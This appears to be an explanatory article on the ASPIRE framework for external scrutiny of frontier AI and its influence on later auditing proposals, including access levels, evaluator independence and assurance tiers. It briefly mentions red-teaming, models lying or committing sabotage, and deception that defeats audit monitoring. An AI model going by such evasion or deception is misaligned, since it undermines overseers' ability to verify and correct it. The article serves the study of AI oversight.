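# The reception and influence of Everett Smith's ASPIRE proposals for external scrutiny of frontier AI

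## What did the ASPIRE paper propose?

ASPIRE is a set of six requirements for examining frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, from outside the companies that build them. The letters stand for Access, Searching attitude, Proportionality to the risks, Independence, Resources and Expertise. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) set out the framework in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a short paper for a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code.

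In 2023, outsiders who wanted to test a frontier AI model depended largely on voluntary access, which the developer could limit or withdraw. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had begun to invite external testers. Fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The UK had put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Security Institute, which is one of several government bodies (often called AI safety institutes) that test advanced models. The European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, to require developers to involve independent experts in designing and testing these models.

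Everett Thornton Smith was the second of the paper's ten authors and listed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, as his only affiliation. Markus Anderljung, also at the Centre, was the corresponding author. The paper does not list individual contributions, so its ideas belong to the group. Smith was later a fellow at RAND, a US policy research organisation, where he co-wrote a working paper with three others. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the EU set up a body of vetted independent researchers to write and update standards for evaluating general-purpose AI models. Smith also co-wrote another RAND paper in 2025.

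### Why outsiders should examine the models

Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models could worsen discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, or help someone obtain biological weapons. How far any of this happens depends on decisions about training, release and use, which they think developers should not make alone. Users can choose between models and put pressure on the companies, civil society groups can campaign for better standards, and legislators can write rules that fit the problem, but all of them need reliable information first. The paper describes such information as "far from sufficient" for good governance, though "close to a necessary condition". It compares AI with medicines, aircraft, nuclear power and finance, where it is hard to imagine a society ensuring safety without trustworthy facts about the product.

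A frontier model's developer holds most of the facts about it. Anderljung and colleagues regard developers' own risk assessments as valuable and hold developers primarily responsible for safety, but they give two reasons for not relying on those assessments alone. The first is that developers may conceal risks. Tobacco companies had data showing that their products were harmful and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years, and AI developers will face similar incentives. (For this episode, the paper cites papers from a case against the American Bar Association, evidently by mistake, but this does not affect the argument.) The second is that a developer may never find the problem. It may prefer not to look, and even a company that looks hard may miss it because the system has an enormous range of possible uses and its inner workings are notoriously difficult to understand.

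This second reason is the stronger of the two. The tobacco case shows that a profitable industry can hide evidence, but the paper gives no example of an AI developer doing the same. Concealment might also have a simpler remedy, such as a law forcing companies to hand over their test results, but such a law would not reveal flaws that the companies had never discovered. Finding those takes more people, with different skills and motives.

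The authors call this involvement of outsiders "external scrutiny". An outsider is anyone the developer does not employ, including government agencies, academics, non-profits and private firms. The term covers third-party audits, in which an independent body systematically checks a developer's claims or its compliance with a standard, and evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do. It also covers red-teaming and open-ended research. The authors want to learn what a model is capable of, whether it reliably acts as its users and developers intend, and how it affects the world, for instance through its effects on jobs or the spread of disinformation.

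### The six requirements

Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny could give people a false sense of security. Their example is Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its external auditors failed to report a continuing fraud. The auditors lacked independence from Enron's management and had reasons not to criticise it. They worked to formulaic standards, and the committee overseeing them was short of expertise and resources. Four of the six requirements correspond fairly directly to these faults. The other two, access and proportionality, have more to do with AI models themselves, which outsiders cannot inspect without help and which vary widely in how dangerous they are.

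The paper discusses access in more detail than any other requirement. Evaluators distinguish black-box access, which shows them only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box access, which also shows them its internals. The paper's second appendix lists nine kinds of access, which range from black-box to white-box and then extend beyond the model itself.

| What scrutinizers need | What it allows them to do |
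|---|---|
| Efficient sampling | Send many queries automatically, change how the model selects its words, and read the probabilities behind each output |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further, to bring out the full range of its abilities |
| The base model | Test a version without safety measures, to learn what users could do if they disabled the safeguards |
| Model families and older versions | Compare models that differ in size, data or training, and predict what future ones will do |
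| Model internals | Study the model's inner computations for the causes of its behaviour, with methods still in their infancy in 2023 |
| Training data | Anticipate failures from what the model learned; a description of the sources and of how the developer cleaned them may be enough |
| All components of the deployed system | Test the model together with the smaller models, software and tools around it |
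| Third-party data on impact | Trace effects in the world, for instance with data from social media companies on AI-generated disinformation |
| Information about the model | Learn the training method, the computing power involved and the results of internal tests |

Wider access raises the risk that someone will steal the model, or that details of its training will spread and help someone else build an equally capable one. Because neither can be reversed, ASPIRE proposes structured access, in which outsiders work with a model through a controlled interface, usually in the cloud, and never hold a copy. It notes that outsiders can study even a base model this way without the developer handing over its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

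Anderljung and colleagues want scrutinizers to have a searching attitude rather than test by checklist. Scrutinizers should try to "break" a model, by drawing out undesirable behaviour, and to "stretch" it, by finding the upper limit of what it can do. Standard tests, or benchmarks, are easy to compare and often informative, but they go out of date quickly as models improve, and in 2023 researchers were still developing them for some of the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. Companies can also game them, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that scrutinizers are closer to scientists than to auditors, because auditors compare a system with established best practice, and little existed for frontier models. They add that scrutinizers need incentives to find faults and legal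 protection when they act in good faith, citing congressional testimony by Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's ten authors.

Under the heading of proportionality, the ASPIRE paper says that scrutiny should increase with risk, because scrutiny takes time and money. The signs of risk include how capable the model is, how novel its design is, how prone it is to accidents and how open it is to misuse. They also include how the model will be used, such as in medicine or law enforcement, and how many people it will affect. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone has evaluated it, so the paper proposes that regulators start from predictions based on earlier models and then raise or lower scrutiny as results come in. It cites the precedent of aviation, where a change to an existing aircraft faces less scrutiny than a new design.

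Independence, in the authors' account, depends on who takes the decisions. They draw on earlier work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues on outside oversight of AI, and list four sets of decisions over which a developer must give up some control:

- Selection and pay. A developer that picks the scrutinizers and sets their compensation can put pressure on them and reward friendly treatment.
- Scope and methods. A developer that decides which questions scrutinizers may ask can put the important ones off limits.
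- Access. Whoever decides which scrutinizers get in, and how far, holds "de-facto veto power" over the whole activity.
- What happens to the results. A developer that can stop scrutinizers from informing regulators or the public can make their findings useless.

The paper's wording is "some control". It does not propose that developers withdraw from these decisions entirely or specify how much control is too much.

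To show why scrutiny needs adequate resources, the paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes it attributes in part to a certification process rushed by Boeing's competitive delivery schedule. New drugs and aircraft designs can go through several years of testing before sale, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had six months. The 737 MAX was itself a modification of an existing aircraft, so aviation is a weaker precedent for lighter scrutiny of modified models than the paper suggests in its discussion of proportionality. Besides time, scrutinizers need computing power and pay that can attract leading experts, and the authors expect developers to supply much of this. The requirements for resources and independence may therefore conflict, since a company could gain influence over the people it funds to examine it. One way to avoid this would be to have developers pay for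 scrutinizers they do not choose, but the paper does not work out a mechanism.

The last requirement is expertise. Because frontier models are so general, no single team could know enough about every field in which one might cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues therefore ask for a range of institutions, disciplines, languages and cultures. Some questions also need very deep knowledge, such as whether a model could help to make a biological weapon. Judging that takes people who understand pathogens and weapons proliferation, and perhaps only a few government bodies have such people.

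### When scrutiny should take place

The ASPIRE paper proposes involving outsiders throughout a model's life. Before and during training, scrutinizers could study smaller models of the same type or inspect the training data to estimate whether the finished model will be too capable for the developer's safety measures. They could also check whether a company keeps to its responsible scaling policy, a public commitment to hold back development or release when a model becomes too dangerous for the protections in place. Early findings also matter for security, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

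Just before release, scrutinizers would act as malicious users to stress-test the safeguards, and their results would inform the decision whether to release the model and in what form. Scrutiny would continue after release because users have often discovered abilities that nobody knew of at launch, for example by wording instructions cleverly or connecting a model to other software. A model that looked harmless at release may therefore prove more dangerous years later. If a company offers the model only through its own interface, it can still strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or recall the model.

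### Recommendations to policymakers

Anderljung and colleagues first recommend that governments replace voluntary access with a legal duty to give qualified external scrutinizers sufficient and secure access. An accreditation or vetting scheme could decide who qualifies, perhaps based on expertise, independence and trustworthiness with dangerous information. They also propose a dedicated research interface, which companies, a government body or a partnership of the two could develop and a third party could manage. Public support for structured access tools and privacy-enhancing technologies would make such access safer.

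Several proposals aim to keep scrutinizers curious. The authors call for safe harbours, which are rules or promises that protect good-faith researchers from legal action or from retaliation such as account suspension. They reason that scrutinizers who fear punishment for honest mistakes will retreat to checklists. They would also have several independent teams examine the same model, ideally with pay that rewards the teams that expose flaws. They want official standards to define what scrutinizers look for, including particular dangerous capabilities, but to leave the choice of methods open so that practice can develop. To make scrutiny proportionate, regulators could sort models into classes similar to the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter examination at each higher level.

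The paper recommends independence standards for all four sets of decisions: selection and pay, scope and methods, access, and the use of results. Standard contracts would cut paperwork and prevent companies from imposing unreasonable non-disclosure agreements. The scrutinizers would also face supervision, including rules on conflicts of interest. To build expertise, the paper recommends that governments fund the training of evaluators outside the companies and lend their own specialists where national security is at stake.

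The paper's most concrete recommendation is that frontier models of the 2023 generation undergo at least six months of "external scrutiny or red-teaming" before deployment, and longer as the risks increase. OpenMined, the employer of co-author Lacey Strahm, describes this as six months of external evaluation in its summary, *Building a Framework for External Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models*. The paper gives no calculation for the figure. Its only AI precedent is GPT-4, which was tested for six months, and it does not say how much of that testing outsiders carried out. The figure is best read as a judgement that later models should be tested for at least as long as GPT-4 was.

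### Limits the authors acknowledge

Apart from the six months, most of the recommendations state an aim without specifying the institution, the budget or the penalties. Anderljung and colleagues say this was deliberate, because the detailed choices depend on circumstances and political context. They preferred to recommend what seemed clearly beneficial in many situations, even if that made the recommendations less concrete.

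The ASPIRE paper also acknowledges that scrutiny, even when done well, is unlikely to find all the important risks, and that people may put too much faith in a model that has passed. Scrutiny has an effect only if it changes important decisions. A scrutinizer with full access could establish that a model was dangerous and still have no means of stopping its release, so regulators and the public may need more power over AI developers than they had in 2023.

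## Who has cited the paper, and what did they use it for?

Anderljung and colleagues left most of the practical detail to others, so ASPIRE's influence depends on how later authors used it. A citation alone is weak evidence of influence, because authors often cite a paper only to support a general point. The evidence is stronger when a later work applies the six requirements or says that it builds on them. If a later text recommends something similar but no citation or other record connects it to ASPIRE, the two only resemble each other, and both may have drawn on the same earlier source.

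At least two later papers cite ASPIRE, both co-written by ASPIRE authors. One mentions it in passing, and the other names it among the works it builds on. The co-authors' own organisations also publicised the ASPIRE paper. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where co-author Joe O'Brien was a researcher, announced it in a short post that credits Anderljung with leading the work, and OpenMined published a summary. This publicity is weaker evidence of influence because it doesn't show that anyone outside the group had taken up the framework.

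### A passing citation on access

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) catalogues unsolved technical problems that hinder AI governance, such as how to verify which data a company used to train a model. Its chapter on access opens with the point that third-party audits will probably require outside access to AI systems, and cites ASPIRE there along with four other works. The citation reads "Anderljung et al., 2023b", which the reference list confirms is the ASPIRE paper, with Smith as second author. Smith did not work on *Open Problems*, but four other ASPIRE authors did: Anderljung, Benjamin Bucknall (one of the two lead authors), Lisa Soder and Robert Trager.

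The sentence would be just as well supported without the citation to ASPIRE. The chapter's detailed discussion of model access relies on other works, including a 2023 report by Bucknall and Trager on structured access for outside researchers. Anderljung and colleagues also refer readers to that report for more detail on their list of access types. Writers on researcher access therefore have good reason to cite the report instead of ASPIRE, even for ideas that appear in both.

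Some of the open problems resemble ASPIRE's requests. ASPIRE asks that older models stay available for study. Reuel and colleagues point out that companies often replace a model without notice, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier experiments, and they call for good practice on announcing model retirements. They also ask whether secure hardware and encryption could let an evaluator test a model closely without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the company. These passages cite other authors, so they are not evidence that ASPIRE shaped the research agenda.

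### An auditing framework that builds on ASPIRE

The firmest case is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which proposes that independent auditors, mostly private ones under public oversight, verify what AI companies say about safety and security. The auditors would also use non-public information to check the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. Anderljung, Bucknall, Trager and Soder are among the 48 authors, but Smith is not. The paper notes that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim in it.

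In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues state that their vision "builds on prior work outlining frameworks for AI auditing". They list eight such works, including ASPIRE, which they describe as "external scrutiny requirements for frontier LLMs". They thus credit ASPIRE as an influence, but they do not specify what they took from each work, and they also draw lessons from financial auditing, aviation, food safety and computer security. The two papers have at least four authors in common, who may have brought some of the ideas with them.

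The proposal's eight design principles cover the risks an audit should address, the company as a whole, levels of assurance, access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigour and clear communication. ASPIRE's requirements for access, independence and expertise all reappear, usually in more detail.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access not only to the model but also to records of computing power, incident reports, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. They share ASPIRE's concern about theft and leaks, and suggest secure environments in which auditors can work without taking sensitive material away. They say these environments should also hide the auditors' tests from the company, which could otherwise prepare its models for them. ASPIRE had used the example of Volkswagen to warn of the same kind of gaming.

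Brundage and colleagues turn parts of ASPIRE's general requirement for independence into specific rules. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company, people who move between the company and the auditor should observe a waiting period, and pay should not depend on the findings. Like ASPIRE, they leave open who should pay. They recognise that an auditor may hope for future work from the company it examines, and want progress on other payment models by the end of 2026.

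Both papers accept that no single organisation has all the expertise required. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. ASPIRE puts more emphasis on a range of cultures, languages and disciplines, and on separate teams that compete to expose a model's flaws. The 2026 proposal requires several independently selected teams only at the highest level of assurance.

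### What the 2026 proposal adds

ASPIRE mostly takes the model as the thing to examine, although it also covers the software around the model and the developer's safety commitments. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and give four ways in which it can happen:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved public product and misses a riskier version that the company uses internally.
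- The company changes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, and the system no longer behaves as it did in the tests.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination, for example when a model gains tools and works on long tasks.
- The public interface is secure, but the company protects the model's weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

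Their auditors would therefore examine the models and systems, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because unexplained use of computing power might point to an undisclosed training run.

Continuous monitoring is meant to address the second of these errors. ASPIRE already recommends scrutiny throughout a model's life but does not specify how long a finding remains valid. Brundage and colleagues propose assessing slow-moving matters such as safety culture in depth once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews, and automated tools would monitor for changes in behaviour. Each conclusion would come with stated assumptions and lapse when they no longer held.

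The most distinctive addition is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they can and cannot detect | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, and a few internal documents | Can find obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards; largely takes the company at its word | Already |
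| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and staff in several departments | Can find negligence and selective reporting; cannot exclude hidden systems or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Can find most concealment; may miss deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
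| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with inspections at short notice | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs; may miss entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues set AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. ASPIRE calls for adequate resources but does not estimate their cost.

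The four assurance levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked, whereas the risk classes that ASPIRE recommends under proportionality would rank models by how dangerous they are. A harmless model could therefore in principle receive an AAL-4 audit. A regulator could use the two scales together by requiring a higher level of assurance for a more dangerous class of model.

By ASPIRE's standards, the recommended minimum is modest. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons for external scrutiny, one of which is that developers may conceal risks, yet an AAL-1 auditor has little means of discovering this. An AAL-1 audit can take only a few weeks, whereas ASPIRE calls for at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before release. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because ASPIRE's six months could include the work of several teams. Even so, a company could meet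 the 2026 minimum and fall well short of what ASPIRE recommended in 2023. Brundage and colleagues present AAL-1 as a starting point and describe it as the peak of current practice. Among the first audits at this level, they count a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

ASPIRE's first recommendation is a legal duty to give qualified outsiders access, but the eight next steps in the 2026 proposal do not include one. Brundage and colleagues instead seek to persuade companies to take part through audit requirements in government purchasing and clearer rules on insurance. Their next steps do include accreditation for auditors, safe harbours for good-faith research and a body to oversee the auditors, all of which resemble ASPIRE's recommendations.

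### Auditors and scientists

ASPIRE compares scrutinizers to scientists because established best practice for frontier models hardly existed in 2023. Brundage and colleagues found in 2026 that there were still no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing these systems. They want companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to develop them. By their definition, an audit gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

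Under ASPIRE, scrutinizers should also verify what developers say, but the searching attitude it calls for is meant for dangers that no standard covers yet. The 2026 proposal allows for this by letting auditors choose their own methods, widen an inquiry when they notice a problem and use loosely structured red-teaming to look for unfamiliar failures. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar recommendation, that standards should set the objectives and leave the methods open.

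The two approaches differ more clearly in how the work is planned. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as scientists do to avoid reinterpreting results afterward. This suits tests of specific claims, such as whether a safeguard blocks requests for help with a weapon. It suits open-ended exploration less well, because the most important discovery may answer a question that nobody asked in advance. ASPIRE regarded such exploration as essential, but an auditor who owes a verdict on fixed criteria will probably cut it first if time or money runs short. The 2026 paper also describes audits as active collaboration with the company, which can correct problems before the auditor publishes, whereas ASPIRE would rather pay rival teams to find flaws.

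### When "Anderljung et al., 2023" is a different paper

Counting mentions of "Anderljung et al., 2023" overstates ASPIRE's citations, because the same label also refers to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a longer and more general paper on managing the risks of the most capable models. That paper appeared in July 2023, four months before ASPIRE. Trager and Jonas Schuett contributed to both papers, but Smith did not contribute to the earlier one, which has 24 authors. Reuel and colleagues cite both, as 2023a and 2023b, and Brundage and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using numbered references.

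In a discussion of how to keep external assessments independent, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites "Anderljung et al., 2023" for the concern that only a few well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous evaluations. The only 2023 work by Anderljung and others in its reference list is *Frontier AI Regulation*, although a reader who knew ASPIRE would assume from the context that ASPIRE was the paper cited.

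In the same discussion, Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often choose and finance their assessors, define the scope of the work and may be able to block negative findings. This closely matches ASPIRE's account of independence, but the resemblance does not show influence, because both papers take the point from the 2022 work on outside oversight by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. Ziosi and colleagues are linked to ASPIRE indirectly through the 2026 auditing proposal, but they cite it for a description of what external assessments usually cover.

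Schuett co-wrote both ASPIRE and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025). The later paper cites "Anderljung et al., 2023" once for the risks specific to frontier AI and once in a list of works on auditing AI systems. The first citation fits *Frontier AI Regulation* and the second would fit ASPIRE. But citations of different works with the same name and year normally have letters after the year, and these don't, so both probably refer to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

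The paper's subject is nevertheless close to ASPIRE's. In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, the policy for how it will manage catastrophic risks. Under ASPIRE, scrutinizers would also check whether companies keep such commitments. Homewood and colleagues describe several versions that a company could adopt voluntarily. In the least demanding, a large accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most demanding, subject experts join the accountants every twelve months, examine technical systems and interview staff, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

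The least demanding version would fail several of ASPIRE's requirements, above all those on access and on what happens to the results. Even the most demanding version would not show that a company is safe, because a company could fully comply with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues explicitly treat compliance and the adequacy of the framework as separate questions.

### Smith's later work on evaluation standards

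Smith co-wrote a second RAND paper, published in June 2025, with Patricia Paskov and Soder. *Toward Best Practices for AI Evaluation and Governance* proposes an EU task force on standards for evaluating general-purpose AI models. It returns to the idea of the 2024 working paper that Paskov and Smith had worked on together.

Such a task force could help with the problem, raised in ASPIRE, that tests go out of date as models improve. Soder and Smith had both worked on ASPIRE, so some continuity in their thinking is likely, but shared authors do not establish that the proposal drew on the six requirements. The proposal is also narrower, since evaluation standards concern how to carry out the tests, while ASPIRE addresses who should examine a model and under what conditions.

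Brundage and colleagues also cite the RAND proposal on evaluation standards, which Smith co-wrote, as he did ASPIRE. They list it among recent evaluation frameworks that they regard as positive developments, and they cite it for the principle that auditors should document their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work. That is a more specific point than the one they cite ASPIRE for.

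### A test of how much access auditors need

Some recent research examines ASPIRE's assumptions but has no established connection to the paper. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ask whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. None of the three worked on ASPIRE, but Daniel Ho co-wrote the earlier work by Raji and colleagues on which ASPIRE bases its account of independence. Influence can therefore be traced from Ho's work to ASPIRE, but not from ASPIRE to Ho's work.

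Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three tasks. They varied each probe's access to the model's internals, its query limit and its size, and measured how well it performed.

In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying degrees of unfairness for this task. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than deeper access did. The second task was to detect whether a developer had given the auditor the model's real response or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this task. The third was to recognise lies told by four large language models. Access to one layer of the model's internal computations was crucial, while further layers added little. When the lies were of kinds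 absent from the probes' training, deeper access did not always help, but larger probes still did.

ASPIRE treats access and resources as separate requirements and calls for enough of both. The experiments suggest that one can sometimes replace the other, so an auditor who cannot see inside a model might still measure unfairness well with more queries. Such substitution works much less well when a company may be manipulating the evidence, which is when it has most reason to refuse deeper access. However, the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers built, and a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

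## Can scrutiny be independent if companies control access?

Outside evaluators usually need a company's permission to examine anything about a frontier model that ordinary customers cannot see. If access is voluntary, the company can refuse it, narrow it to exclude the most important questions, or end it after an unwelcome finding. Even without a threat, evaluators who hope to test the company's next model have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and readers cannot tell whether this affected a report.

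Anderljung and colleagues accept most of this objection. They warn that companies that control access can veto scrutiny, and they want the law to require access. The objection therefore applies mainly to voluntary practice, but it would also apply to ASPIRE if companies adopted it as a voluntary code and kept the final say over access.

### Where the argument comes from

The ASPIRE paper takes its account of independence from *Outsider Oversight* by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), which compares audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection, transport and health care. Every audit system they surveyed in these fields gave auditors some way to see confidential information. They regard the lack of such access as the most serious weakness in external AI audits. They also argue that an external audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company selects and pays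 the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the results.

Permission did not guarantee useful access. Social scientists who worked with Facebook faced delays and received incomplete data, with no clear guide to what it meant. Researchers who worked without permission, including a New York University group that studied how Facebook delivers advertisements, faced legal threats. The Facebook collaboration also suggests that a legal duty to provide access would not fully solve the problem, since a company could comply slowly or hand over unusable material.

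Raji and colleagues also cite an analysis of workplace audits conducted by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Managers had screened the information and interviews that the auditors received, and the audits missed several major violations. Most of this evidence comes from other industries, and Raji and colleagues describe their survey as selective. They add that the safeguards may depend on one another, so better access might help only if the auditors are also independent.

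Critics of company-controlled access rarely discuss ASPIRE. Raji and colleagues wrote a year before it appeared, and the 2026 auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues builds on it. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) criticise how companies and standards bodies organise audits. They cite ASPIRE once, to support their view that auditing needs continuing engagement with everyone it affects. None of the five worked on ASPIRE, so this citation, though minor, comes from outside the original group. They also credit *Frontier AI Regulation* with the idea that AI governance is an information problem. ASPIRE has a section with almost exactly that title, so they may have confused the two papers.

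### How much access evaluators get

Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that companies took part in outside evaluations voluntarily and negotiated the terms in confidential contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Most evaluators had only black-box access, often the same as any customer's. The minority who could test a model before release usually had a few weeks at most, and often only days. Tight limits on queries and unannounced changes to the model could spoil their results. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' tests, and such training could make later results unreliable.

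Evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues infer that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access. The incentive is clear, but their discussion of independence gives no example of an evaluator who softened a finding for this reason. Confidential contracts would make such a case hard for outsiders to detect, so the lack of examples is only weak reassurance.

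Companies' own policies offer evaluators little protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. All twelve scored 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its methods for evaluating capabilities. Anthropic scored highest for letting outsiders repeat those evaluations, at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%.

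The scores for external audits were higher. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% because it commits to annual audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, which check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures work.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A company could let evaluators publish freely without having promised to. But if a company scored zero, an evaluator in a dispute with it would have no public promise to cite. Even a published promise may not last. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but its August version dropped this and said only that it might show vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications.

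### Who controlled the evaluation? Two cases

ASPIRE's four decisions (on selection and pay, scope and methods, access, and the use of results) provide a way to compare how independent particular evaluations are. Raji and colleagues describe a case in which the company controlled all four. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled the audit's scope. The audit covered the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue managed public communication of the results and required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

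The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. These tests were more independent in at least one respect, because the institutes are government bodies and do not need the companies' fees. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The companies still chose whether to take part.

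They also decided how much the institutes could see, although this was more than most evaluators get. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew in January 2026, these tests and similar pilots by the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research had gone no further than the following:

- testing through an interface, including versions of a model without its usual safeguards
- the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
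- some internal documents and one staff interview
- private statements in which the company vouched for particular facts

Much less is public about who controlled the scope and the results. AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers, but Brundage and colleagues describe even its disclosures as limited. Evaluation contracts, including their terms on publication, are rarely public. Readers generally cannot find out whether a company refused an institute's request for access, whether any questions were off limits, or whether the company could edit or delay the report. The institutes could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the terms of each test and a list of refused requests.

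Public funding brings a different risk, because governments can pressure their own institutes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. They favour mostly private auditors under public oversight, partly to prevent any single institution from gaining too much power over AI.

### Who should pay?

ASPIRE expects developers to fund much of the scrutiny, which conflicts with its requirement for independence if they also choose the scrutinizers or set their fees. Computing power raises the same problem. The ASPIRE paper suggests that developers could offer credits for using their interfaces, but a company that issues credits can limit how many tests an evaluator runs. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the number of tests could matter more than the depth of access for some tasks.

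Raji and colleagues found strong evidence from other industries that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their results. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common pool distributed by the government rather than from the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

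The trial is the most relevant evidence because it tested a remedy. Its results may not fully apply to frontier AI, where experts often disagree about what counts as an accurate assessment. The main remedies that Raji et al. and Brundage et al. discuss all have drawbacks or limits.

| Remedy | How it would help | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Companies pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators | Someone must set the levy and run the fund fairly |
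| Payment by insurers | Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate results | They have less reason to look for harms that their policies do not cover |
| Assignment by a third party | A regulator or accreditation body picks the evaluator, so companies cannot shop for a lenient one | That body needs expertise, which many regulators lack |
| Disclosure | Evaluators publish their contract terms and financial ties | Readers learn about a conflict of interest, but it remains |
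| Cooling-off periods | Staff must wait before moving between a company and its evaluator | The pool of qualified people is already small |
| Limits on income from one client | Evaluators can afford to lose any single company's business | Other fields use limits of 10% or 15%, which may be unworkable with so few frontier developers |
| Rotation | A new evaluator brings a fresh view | Knowledge of the company is lost, and the evidence for benefits is mixed |

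Paying auditors from a pooled fund and having a third party assign them would most directly resolve the conflict within ASPIRE. Brundage and colleagues leave the choice of payment model open because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. As a compromise on cooling-off periods, they suggest letting people who have recently left a company do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

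Evaluators rely on a mix of philanthropic money and payments from companies. Philanthropy makes them less dependent on companies, but people can still doubt their impartiality for other reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Rules about company payments would not answer this criticism, but drawing evaluators from a wider range of institutions and disciplines, as ASPIRE recommends, might help.

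A better payment system also would not force a company to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do. But a company could avoid an adverse conclusion by never agreeing to an audit, unless the law or its customers required one.

### The companies' case

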